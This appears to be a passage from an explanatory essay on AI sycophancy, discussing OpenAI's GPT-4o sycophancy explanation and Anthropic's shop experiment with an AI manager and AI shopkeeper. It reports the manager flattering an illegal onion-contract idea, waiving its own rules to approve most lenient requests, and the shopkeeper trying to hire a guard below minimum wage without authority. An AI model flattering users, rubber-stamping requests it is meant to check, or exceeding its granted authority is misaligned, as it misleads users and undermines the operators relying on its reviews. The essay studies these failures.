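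OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That might help, since people may come to regret an answer they enjoyed at the time. But long-term satisfaction is still approval, and a user who has grown used to flattery may stay satisfied with it. OpenAI later decided to let problems such as deception or a faulty personality block a release. That comes closer to a check that doesn't depend on approval, if someone tests for those problems.

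### An AI manager that approved too readily

Seymour Cash, the AI chief executive in Anthropic's shop experiment, set firm rules in its messages to Claudius, the AI shopkeeper. Every financial decision needed Cash's approval, and no price could go below a 50% margin. Cash turned down more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers, but it approved such requests eight times as often as it denied them, so it must have granted more than 800.

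The rules had little force because Cash both announced them and decided when to waive them. Anthropic suspects that many of the agents' mistakes came from their training to be helpful, which led them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, approval in training can make agents lenient when they review requests as well as eager when they carry them out.

Cash was also quick to praise unusual ideas. An engineer at Anthropic proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash called the arrangement "Brilliant!" and began working out the terms, and Claudius raised no objection. When another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts, Cash immediately canceled the plan and apologized for overreaching.

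This shows that an outside anchor can work well when somebody supplies it. Cash had no pride or investment in the deal to make backing down hard. But it gave in to the objection as easily as it had accepted the proposal, so a person with a bad argument might also have talked it out of a good decision.

Having a manager did not always make Claudius more careful. After a report of shoplifting, it tried to hire an employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. When someone told it that it had no authority to hire people, it replied that the job would have needed the chief executive's approval anyway. A subordinate that expects a superior to catch its mistakes can propose more freely, and in this shop the chief executive approved most requests.

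None of this amounts to runaway escalation. The excess was mainly refunds, store credits and excessive praise, and much of the pressure came from customers who wanted cheap goods. Anthropic also changed the models, tools and instructions during the experiment, so the sales figures can't be used to isolate Cash's effect as manager. Anthropic concluded that Cash had helped little and might have done harm. One of the most helpful changes was a fixed procedure that made Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering a customer.
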